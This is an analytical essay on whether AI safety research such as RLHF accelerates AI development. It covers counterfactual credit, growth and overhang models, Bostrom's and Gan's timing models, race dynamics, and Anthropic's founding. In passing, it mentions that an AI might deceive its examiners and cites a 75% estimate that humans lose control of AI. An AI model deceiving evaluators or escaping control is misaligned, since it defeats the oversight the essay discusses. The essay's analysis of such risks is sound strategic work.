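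Christiano attributed the disagreement to a general difference in how he and Habryka explain history. He thinks "fundamentals matter more", while Habryka thinks events are more contingent and random. If fundamentals such as computing power and commercial demand determine roughly when AI reaches a given level, removing one inventor changes little. If accidents matter more, a few people's choices can send the field in another direction. Conjecture, which holds a strong version of the second view, thinks the field could have settled on collections of small, specialised systems if GPT-2 and GPT-3 hadn't drawn attention to large language models.

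We can't settle how much RLHF sped up AI from one run of history. Cases where separate teams reached the same method would help, because the time between them shows roughly how long the field would have waited without the first team. RLHF offers few such cases, since the people who knew how to do it had often worked together. I would guess that others would very likely have come up with the idea anyway, but that its commercial success was less certain to come when it did. Christiano suggested a better way to put the question: how much investment did ChatGPT move forward, and by how long?

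### Why the credit doesn't add up

Another of Christiano's objections to the $10 billion was that AI investment also depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising effectiveness of transformers. He argued that if each of these gets as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total is far more than the variation to be explained.

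He soon noticed a mistake in his own argument. The variances of independent influences add up to the total variance, but their sizes don't add up the same way. Suppose annual AI investment has a standard deviation, roughly its typical distance from the average, of $100 billion. Measured in billions, its variance is 100² = 10,000. A hundred independent influences that each move investment up or down by $10 billion contribute 10² = 100 apiece, which adds up to 10,000. Each influence does have an effect of $10 billion, and together those effects total $1 trillion, but investment typically strays from its average by only $100 billion because some influences push it up while others push it down.

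Credit can also add up to more than the total when contributions depend on each other. If a company needed both of its founders, each founder's counterfactual effect is everything the company achieved, so their effects add up to twice that. The reverse happens if two teams find the same method in the same week. Each team's counterfactual effect is zero because the other team found it too, but the field wouldn't have had the method without either team.

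A researcher deciding alone should ask what changes if only she abstains, but someone who urges 300 researchers to abstain should ask what changes if all those who listen abstain together. The combined effect can be much larger or smaller than the sum of the individual effects. Conjecture made a related point when it warned that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher dismissed her own.

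Habryka and Christiano came much closer once they agreed on what they were measuring. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, that it varied by about 50% between years, and that half of this variation depended on how well products did. By these guesses, product performance accounted for $50–125 billion, of which $10 billion is 8–20%. Christiano, who had assumed a narrower definition of investment, was happy to accept that ChatGPT had raised Habryka's broader total by 2–5%.

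Christiano then guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into AGI than most AI spending and saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. These estimates cover all of ChatGPT's effect, so if RLHF accounts for half of it, which was Habryka's minimum, his estimate for RLHF is 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano would presumably say days, because he thought imitation would have done almost as well. They still disagree by a lot, but by much less than "not that important" and "$10 billion" suggest.

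In a comment on Conjecture's essay, Christiano also tried to calculate how the harm from acceleration compares with the benefit for safety research in general. Let A be safety researchers' share of all AI researchers, B the amount a typical safety researcher speeds up capabilities compared with someone working on them directly, and C the harm of a month's progress in capabilities divided by the benefit of a month's progress in safety. The harm from acceleration is then A × B × C times the value of the safety work. With A between 1% and 10%, B at 10% and C at 10, the harm is 1–10% of the benefit.

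He thought most critics disagreed with him about B. Some seemed to put it at 100%, or even ten times that for good alignment work, in which case the harm could equal or exceed the benefit. RLHF is the obvious case for a high B, but it shouldn't be treated as typical because it is the safety method that became most famous for its commercial use.

### How many days a gain saves

Suppose a researcher makes AI 1% more capable, and nobody else would have made the same improvement. How much sooner AGI arrives as a result depends on how capability grows.

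If capability grows exponentially, doubling every D days, then C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/D), and it reaches a threshold C* after D × log₂(C*/C₀) days. Raising C₀ by 1% shortens this time by D × log₂(1.01), or about 0.0144 × D days. That is about three days if the doubling time is seven months (213 days), and less than two if it is four months. The time saved doesn't depend on C* or C₀, so it is the same however far away the threshold is and whether the gain comes early or late.

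A lasting change in the rate of growth has a larger effect. If everything moves 1% faster from now on, reaching AGI takes T/1.01 days instead of T, which saves about 0.99% of T. If AGI was five years away, that saves 18 days.

Growth might also be hyperbolic, meaning that its percentage rate rises with capability, perhaps because better AI helps people build the next AI. In the simplest version, dC/dt = kC², and capability becomes infinite after a time 1/(kC₀). Real capability can't become infinite, so the model must fail at some point, but it may describe the years before that. A one-off 1% gain in capability shortens the remaining time to 1/(1.01 × kC₀), again a reduction of about 0.99%.

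| How capability grows | What the researcher changes | Saved with five years left | Saved with one year left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every seven months | One-off 1% gain | 3 days | 3 days |
| Doubles every four months | One-off 1% gain | Under 2 days | Under 2 days |
| Exponentially, at any speed | Growth rate 1% higher from then on | 18 days | Under 4 days |
| Hyperbolically | One-off 1% gain | 18 days | Under 4 days |

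Replaceability changes these answers a lot. Under exponential growth, if a rival would have made the same gain a year later, progress after that year is the same either way, so the gain saves no time, provided AGI is more than a year away. Under hyperbolic growth, having a 1% gain a year sooner saves about 3.6 days. In practice, the rival would also spend the time she saved on something else, and that may be most of the real effect.

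### Whether early gains compound

Conjecture claimed that a small gain early on an exponential curve can bring catastrophe significantly closer. It drew two curves, one starting slightly above the other and reaching lethal AGI much sooner. Rohin Shah objected that the "small" increase was worth a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. Another commenter argued that a jump that brings AGI in 10 years instead of 15 must contain five years of progress. If AI's capabilities double every seven months, a researcher would have to make AI about 380 times as capable overnight.

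Shah argued that if growth is exponential, one can ignore compounding and just ask how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain now. The calculation above supports him, and his rule also holds for any other growth that depends only on current capability. In all these cases, a gain moves the world to a point on the curve that it would have reached anyway, and growth follows the same path from there. With hyperbolic growth and five years left, for example, the field would take about 18 days to improve by 1%, so a 1% gain now saves those 18 days.

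Conjecture answered with the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year and so becomes far more than $2 billion after ten years. This is correct (it becomes about $12.4 billion), but everyone else's investment grows too. If other investment starts at $100 billion and also grows by 20% a year, the discovery still adds only 2% after ten years, and total investment reaches any given level about 40 days sooner.

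Shah also asked why the discovery should be worth the same amount now as later. If it always attracts $2 billion, it does more when the total is $100 billion than ten years later, when the total is $619 billion and the same sum saves only about six days. On that assumption, an early discovery matters more because $2 billion is a larger share of the total, not because of compounding. Conjecture could defend its conclusion by assuming this or, as one commenter suggested, hyperbolic growth. But it argued for neither, and its drawing shows the kind of growth for which the claim is false.

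Shah's rule can fail when growth depends on something besides capability. Chip production, for instance, takes time however good the current methods are. As part of his argument about overhangs, Christiano guesses that a year's acceleration now might bring AGI only half a year closer. But a commenter from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, described unpublished data on past technologies in which a large advance didn't seem to change the percentage rate of later progress. If so, the time gained would stay the same. The commenter warned that the work was very preliminary and used no rigorous statistics.

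RLHF probably affected AI's pace more through investment than through capability, so its effect may be better described as a lasting rise in the growth rate than as a one-off gain. If ChatGPT raised investment by 2–5% for five years, and each extra percent made progress 1% faster, it would have brought AGI forward by 5 to 12 weeks, close to Habryka's estimate. Christiano thought an investment increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one if it lasted a single year. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about how efficiently investment turns into progress and how long the extra investment lasts, both of which economists could study.

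### What measurements of AI's pace reveal

Researchers measure the pace of AI progress by tracking benchmark scores or the length of the tasks that models can complete. They can use this rate to convert a gain into days of progress, but they have to estimate the size of the gain separately. The measurements also make some claims implausible. If 100 people each claimed to have independently made AI progress 5% faster, and all of them were right, progress would be six times as fast as before, and the data would show that.

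Measurements of AI progress can't isolate one person's contribution. A gain that saves three days is a 1% difference in capability, far too small to detect among models that come out weeks or months apart and differ in size, data and training. Even a large change in the trend has too many possible causes to attribute to one person. After ChatGPT, investment, computing power and the number of researchers all grew, and training methods improved.

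The meaning of "1%" also depends on how progress is measured. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation, but the people who used it much preferred it. RLHF could therefore have seemed to slow AI down slightly if progress was measured by test scores, or to be worth more than a hundredfold increase in model size if it was measured by customers' preferences. Shah's question, how long the field would have taken to get to the same point anyway, avoids this problem only if one first specifies what the field would have had to achieve.

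## Whether slower progress is safer

Safety researchers are trying to solve a hard problem before somebody builds AGI. A later AGI would give them more time, but whether that improves their chances depends on what people do with it.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled how much slowing down could reduce the risk during the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, that period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then supposed that the lab building the AI spends up to a year putting all its computing power into safety research, and afterwards follows its original development path with a smaller share of its computers. The chance of catastrophe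 falls to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than he thinks likely.

That result depends almost entirely on Gan's assumption that 2.9 months of safety research, using all of a lab's computers, halves the danger from later models. At that rate, a year of research reduces the danger by a factor of about 18. If research is a quarter as productive, a year only halves it. Nobody has measured how productive this research would be, and Gan fitted the figure to the AI Futures Project's judgements.

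Gan's model also implies that delay alone increases risk. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger AI model, which depends on how far capability advances, from the danger of keeping an AI model in use, which grows every month. Going slowly spreads the same advances over more months, so it leaves the first danger unchanged and adds to the second. Any benefit has to come from safety work done in the meantime. An engineer who turns down a job at a frontier developer may slow capabilities research, but she doesn't move any of the developer's computers to safety research.

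Governments could also use the time to set up oversight. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the Astral Codex Ten blog about a 2023 debate, describes David Manheim's proposal for an agency that would monitor new frontier models for signs of danger, much as the US Food and Drug Administration checks medicines. Development would pause only until the agency was ready. Such an agency would help less if an AI could deceive its examiners or was dangerous even during testing.

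Slower progress would give institutions time to make aligned superintelligence more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that they don't need this time, because other preparations won't matter if superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, and people can ask it to solve the remaining problems if it is aligned. But institutions affect which of these happens. If a government can inspect a developer and order it to stop, somebody is more likely to finish the alignment work before superintelligence is built.

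The argument for slower progress is weaker when it comes to public understanding, because people seem to learn about AI mainly by seeing it. Christiano thinks that getting a wake-up call like ChatGPT a week earlier did no major harm and may even have helped, since people were doing little to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018.

### Overhang

Critics of slowing down also doubt that much of the delay would last. While developers hold back, an overhang of untapped capacity may accumulate, which they would use up quickly once they resumed.

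A hardware overhang grows when chips keep improving and accumulating while nobody trains larger models on them. A common objection to a six-month pause in the 2023 debate was that it would enlarge this overhang. As *Pause For Thought* explains it, hardware would keep improving during the pause, and companies would then rush to exploit six months of improvements at once. That would leave people less chance to find and fix problems in intermediate systems.

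An overhang of methods consists of techniques that people know, or could easily find, but haven't applied. RLHF would have become part of such an overhang if safety researchers had avoided it, and Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that people would then have underestimated language models for longer. He applied the same argument to spending, and would much rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because developers who start from lower spending have more room to increase it suddenly. He expected these effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

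Suppose that everyone pauses for a year and that catching up afterwards recovers 70% of the lost progress. AGI then arrives about 3.6 months later than it would have without the pause. If AGI was five years away when the pause began, developers make 60 months of progress in the 51.6 months after the pause, which is 16% faster on average. If it was only a year away, they make 12 months of progress in 3.6 months, more than three times as fast.

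In the discussion of Conjecture's essay, one critic of Christiano's argument gave two conditions for closing an overhang to be clearly good. Somebody must be almost certain to close it eventually, and closing it early must not speed up anything that comes later. The second condition fails if impressive demonstrations attract investment, if people who use the better system longer discover more, or if the overhang was the only thing holding back AGI. As an example that meets both conditions, the critic imagined that AGI is X years away and that a button makes X/2 years of progress happen instantly, then nothing happens for X/2 years. AGI arrives on the original date, but researchers have much longer to study advanced systems.

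Progress doesn't necessarily pause after a real discovery. Investment rose after ChatGPT came out, for example. Shah replied that nobody in the dispute considers faster progress good in itself, and that a benefit can count even if it has drawbacks. The critic accepted this and made a weaker claim, that the lost time usually matters more than the smaller overhang. Neither offered measurements, so the disagreement is about how much of the delay would remain.

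Recent events provide little evidence on this. Anthropic postponed a training run at the end of 2026, but the delay is too short and too recent to show whether the company will make up the lost weeks. A company that pauses alone can also copy what its rivals learn in the meantime, which it couldn't do if everyone paused.

In Gan's scenario, a lab's computing power doubles every six months whether or not the lab is training anything. He also gives the example of research going twice as fast with four times the computing power. Under these assumptions, a lab that pauses for a year before the 18-month climb would resume at twice the original speed and complete the climb in roughly 11 months. It would finish about 23 months after the pause began, about five months later than if it had not paused, so it would make up roughly 56% of the pause.

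But Gan also shows that a lab could avoid this steeper climb. If it normally uses half its computers for capabilities research, then after a year's pause it can follow the original path, exactly a year late, with only an eighth of them. It can use the spare computers for safety. A regulator who controlled how labs use their computers could therefore delay progress without creating the overhang. People who give up jobs or cancel subscriptions have no such control, so Christiano's objection is a better argument against their kind of restraint than against a well-enforced pause.

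### Early months and late months

Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, because they can't study realistic forms of deception before then. If he is right, a month of delay now may improve safety much less than a month of delay later.

This makes overhang more serious. In the five-year example, the last year's worth of progress takes 10.3 months instead of 12 if developers catch up at an even pace. Safety researchers gain 5.3 months early on but lose 1.7 months at the end, so they are worse off if a late month is worth more than about three early ones. If developers instead catch up soon after the pause and then return to their normal pace, researchers lose none of the late months.

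In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes a much larger difference than three to one. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have a system that is ready for use as AGI and can test it directly. In one of his scenarios, safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year before the system exists. Afterward, the rate is 70% a year for about 3.6 months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and finally 2%. The first 3.6 months reduce the risk by about 30%, as much as seven years of earlier work, so a month in that period is worth more than 20 early months. The rates are Bostrom's guesses, but a much smaller windfall would still make a late month worth three early ones.

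People who favour a "surgical" pause accept this reasoning and want developers to stop just before AI becomes dangerous. If the most careful developer is two years ahead of its rivals, it could spend almost all of that time on safety and still finish first. But nobody may know when that moment has come or how large the lead is. Waiting to pause also leaves earlier models less protected, and as Gan points out, a late pause can't make up for months in which the risk had already exceeded a regulator's limit.

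Early delay also helps with work that takes years regardless of which AI systems exist, such as training researchers, passing laws and building the inspection methods that a late pause would need. Still, advice that people follow today mostly causes early delay. The objection weakens as AGI gets closer, and it hardly applies if today's models are already similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn what they need.

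### The cost to people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day. If a well-behaved superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each day of delay would deprive some of them of a much longer life. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

He counts only people who already exist and assumes they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately gives people more expected years of life than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance of disaster. This is true for any x below about 97%.

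That comparison leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. To include it, Bostrom uses these quantities:

- m₀ = 1/40 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence.
- m₁ = 1/1,400 is the yearly death rate afterwards, if all goes well.
- p₀ is the chance of disaster if the launch happens today.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).

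The expected years of life remaining, if the launch happens after t years, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait, the chance that the launch goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

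If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

At a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year removes two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die while they wait, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of two points. The gain and loss almost cancel, so the best wait is only about eight months. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

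| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety work goes very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it goes very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when safety work goes at a moderate pace or when the risk is extremely high.

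Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. If people value each later year 3% less than the year before, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year justifies waiting 2.6 years instead of eight months. The same discount lowers the 97% threshold to about 44%, because the distant centuries then count for almost nothing. The best wait is shorter if superintelligence improves the quality of life, or if the worst off, who are often old or ill, get priority. When he adds the safety windfall and lets people choose how fast to reach AGI, it is often best to get there sooner than expected and then pause. In one scenario, where AGI would normally arrive in five years and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to reach it immediately and then wait 1.3 years before using it widely.

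The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The real rate is lower because many people are young, and most of them won't die for decades. A constant death rate is a reasonable simplification for a wait of 40 years, but it makes the harm of a one-year wait about three times too high. With the real rate, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting for years rather than months.

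Averages also hide how much the harm from delay varies between people. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after success, so waiting a year reduces her life expectancy by almost nothing. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year would benefit from waiting only if the delay cut a 20% risk from AGI by nearly nine percentage points.

Most objections to the model concern what it leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom ignores future generations, whose importance Bostrom did much to establish, and most of what living people want besides long and pleasant lives. Many people would refuse even a 1% risk of human extinction for the chance to live to 1,000. Haggstrom also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement Bostrom never mentions.

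Bostrom told readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he doesn't claim his approach is right overall. He said it could be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that the paper doesn't analyze what would be best for humanity's long-term future. He considers who should decide a separate question from what the consequences would be. He also argues that concern for relatives goes both ways, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents'.

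These are fair replies to the charge that he recommends gambling with a 97% risk, but they don't make the model a guide to policy. One reader objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. Under the simple version, they should have done so whenever the chance of success was above 3%.

The model also depends on there being no other way to live much longer. Bostrom acknowledges that the best launch date could be decades later if people came to expect a medical treatment for ageing. He calculates what happens if death rates fall, but doesn't estimate how likely they are to fall.

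### Who builds it, and in what political climate

The last objection, which Grace credited to Alexander, is that careful developers will hold back and reckless ones will build AGI first. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore caps the delay at 12 months, though his model omits the rival's behaviour.

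A small change in who is likely to finish first can cancel the benefit of extra safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one 40%, and that the careless one has a 20% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 16%. If a year's delay cuts both developers' chances of causing a catastrophe by a tenth and doesn't change who finishes first, the risk falls to 14.4%. If the delay also raises the careless developer's chance of finishing first to 25%, the risk is 15.75%, and nearly all the benefit is lost. At 30%, the risk is 17.1%, which is higher than without the delay. This is why a unilateral pause is riskier than one that slows everyone equally.

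The political situation may also get worse. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If it exempts national security, development may move into military programmes with less public oversight. A temporary ban could become permanent, or need an enforcement system that is itself dangerous. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up.

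The main reply is that conditions could also improve during a delay. The careful developer might increase its lead, or governments might agree on inspections. People who want AGI soon because they expect politics to deteriorate are relying on a political forecast, as are those who want to wait for politics to improve. The objection that delay could make things worse is strongest when there is specific evidence for it, such as a careless rival a few months behind. Without such evidence, people can only say that delay makes the outcome less predictable.

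### What an extra year has to achieve

One can calculate how much safer an extra year must make AGI to justify the wait, but the answer depends heavily on whose interests count. If only people now alive matter, the added safety must outweigh the deaths that AGI would have prevented. If all future generations matter, those deaths are a small loss compared with extinction, and the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else ends humanity first.

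Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses this second approach. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. The table below applies the same reasoning with an invented 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes. It shows how many percentage points one extra year must take off the risk from AGI.

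| Risk today | Only living people count, 2.5% die each year | Only living people count, real death rate | All future people count | Reduction if a year removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 5.0 |

If each year of delay removes a tenth of the risk, someone who counts all future people should want the extra year at any of these risk levels. Someone who counts only the living should want it at 50% and, using the real death rate, at 20%, but not at 5%. If a year removes only a hundredth of the risk, even someone who counts all future people should refuse it at 5%.

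The two moral views lead to very different total waits. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months when only people alive today count. The version that counts all future people gives about 29 years, because waiting stays worthwhile until the risk is below 1%.

Someone who favours delay therefore doesn't need to think catastrophe is likely, provided she cares a great deal about future generations. But she does need to believe that the extra year would produce real safety work, and that faster progress afterwards, or a more careless developer winning the race, wouldn't undo the benefit. Someone who opposes delay can accept a 20% risk of catastrophe, but must then believe that an extra year would barely reduce it, that delay would bring new dangers, or that the interests of people now alive should largely decide the matter. Amodei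 hopes to gain a year or two for safety work, while Bostrom would hurry to AGI and then wait. They disagree less than they seem to, because both want extra time when there are powerful systems to study. Neither gives much support to an early slowdown that ends in a rush.

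## When only the careful hold back: races, companies and staff

People who worry about AI are the most likely to listen when asked not to build it, so the advice may change both who builds AGI and when it arrives. This can happen within a company as well as between companies, if worried employees leave and less worried people take over their work.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

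The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, teams usually differ by several points, and a team that drops every precaution gains only one point. If µ is 0.5, a team that drops every precaution beats any rival that keeps them all.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

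Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In their simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Suppose every team has chosen s, and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases the chance of disaster is now higher by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

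s = µ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

Two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.9. If either team cuts its level by 0.01, it gains 0.009 and loses only 0.005, so both keep cutting. They stop at 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

Teams that know more take more risks. If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If everyone knows every team's capability, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. With a lead of ∆, it chooses s = ∆/e, again up to 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

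The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, skill matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always makes disaster less likely, and so does a technology for which skill matters more than haste. Adding a team usually makes disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because an extra team then makes it more likely that the winner is capable enough to take precautions without losing.

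Developers today learn a lot about each other from benchmarks and public releases, so the last column is probably closest to their situation. This seems to count against openness, but secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach agreements, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out. The harm in their model comes from knowing who is ahead, whereas knowing whether a rival keeps its safety promises might well reduce enmity.

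The percentages aren't forecasts. The model also treats every precaution as a pure handicap, whereas some, such as RLHF, help to sell a product.

### When the careful team slows down or stays out

Now suppose two teams, A and B, know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 1. A has a capability of 0.9 and B has 0.5. A leads by 0.4, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and wins with a 60% risk of disaster. If A slows down enough to lose 0.1 of its capability, its lead shrinks to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. If it loses 0.4, the teams are equal, neither can take precautions without falling behind, and disaster is certain. If A loses more than that, B leads and can take some precautions. If A never enters, B has no rival and gains nothing by skipping precautions, so it chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

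A leader therefore makes matters worse by slowing down a little, but much better by staying out altogether. The second result depends on B fearing disaster as much as A does, but people who object to the advice usually have in mind a rival who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

Armstrong and colleagues didn't include such a team, but one is easy to add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B always chooses a safety level of 0.3, whatever the true danger, and that A chooses 0.8. Suppose also that nobody knows any team's capability and that µ is 1. A then finishes first only if its capability exceeds B's by more than 0.5, which happens one time in eight.

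| What the teams do | Chance that A wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out, B chooses 0.3 | None | 70% |
| A enters at 0.8, B stays at 0.3 | 12.5% | 64% |
| A enters at 0.9, B stays at 0.3 | 8% | 65% |
| A enters at 0.8, B drops to 0.2 | 8% | 75% |
| A enters at 0.8, B rises to 0.4 | 18% | 53% |

If B ignores A, the world is slightly safer with A in the race. In that case, extra caution by A can backfire because B wins more often. But A seldom wins, so most of the good or harm it does comes from its effect on B. If B responds to the competition by lowering its safety level from 0.3 to about 0.245, the benefit of A's entry disappears. If A shames B into being a little more careful, the benefit nearly triples.

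### Anthropic as a test case

In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic, promising to put safety first. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei explains how this was supposed to reduce the risk from the whole industry through what he calls a "race to the top". Other companies could adopt Anthropic's published safety methods. Its good practices would attract the best recruits, so competitors would have to match them, and its public reports on risk would help society oversee AI.

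For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He also admits that while a company can do more to improve others' practices if it leads, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Rivals have followed Anthropic at least twice. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, rules for matching its safeguards to its models' dangers, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published similar policies. Those two companies might have done so anyway, because the British government had asked leading companies for such policies ahead of a summit on AI safety. In 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees, and OpenAI then promised the same. The blogger thezvi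 calls these commitments excellent in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but reports that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

These cases show that safety practices can spread from one company to another, though neither practice required a rival to slow down much. thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and considers even Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company that isn't leading can still set an example, though a less powerful one, which weakens the case for being at the front.

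Critics are angriest about speed. One wrote on the LessWrong forum that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists". Much of the evidence concerns what they did before 2021. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most of the seven founders had worked on the 2020 scaling-laws paper, which drew attention to the gains from training larger models. The critic doesn't accept that others would soon have done the same. Google's head of AI research couldn't persuade its executives to spend much more on language models even after GPT-3 came out, and they changed their minds only after ChatGPT. The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

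Even if that guess is right, it is mainly a criticism of the founders' work at OpenAI. The scaling laws and GPT-3 were public by 2021, so founding another company could no longer cause that damage. In 2023, another critic estimated that the new company itself had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. He thought OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 early because a competitor was close behind, and that each company's new features pushed the other to respond.

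The writer he was arguing with, who favoured careful AI companies under some conditions, doubted that delaying a release by some months would delay later models by as long. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have gone on improving the next model, and the established companies already had plenty of money. Politicians would also have noticed AI later. But in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, he had been much less keen on careful companies, because one more competitor could still have added a lot to the race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, an extra competitor also matters more when there are few. When nobody knows any team's capability, with µ and e both at 1, a second team raises the risk from zero to 50%, while a sixth raises it only from 80% to 83%.

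The harm from losing three to five months depends on how much delay reduces risk. If a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, losing three to five months adds 0.5 to 0.8 of a point. Anthropic's research and example would have to reduce the risk by more than that to justify the company's founding. Nobody has measured either effect, but the required reduction isn't absurdly large.

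The guess also dates from 2023, before Anthropic became one of the leaders. Several people who talked with Amodei in the company's early years, including two early investors, came away thinking that Anthropic would not release models ahead of its rivals' best. It did hold back at first, training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and keeping it for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic said advanced the frontier, and its later models have routinely done so. Some employees say Anthropic never explicitly promised to stay behind.

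Anthropic's restraint in 2022 didn't stop a rival from starting the boom a few months later. People who favour careful companies can cite this as proof that one company gains little by waiting. The critic who guessed three to five months would reply that OpenAI hurried because Claude existed. Without records of why OpenAI chose that date, the episode fits both accounts.

An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 answered the charge of acceleration in the same forum discussion. He thought many of the critic's factual claims were wrong, and disagreed about whether Anthropic had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. He said that before joining he had written down events that would make him quit, and that none had happened. Part of his confidence rests on information he can't share, so outsiders can give it only limited weight.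 Another Anthropic employee, who works on capabilities, thinks the job reduces the risk on balance but sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake.

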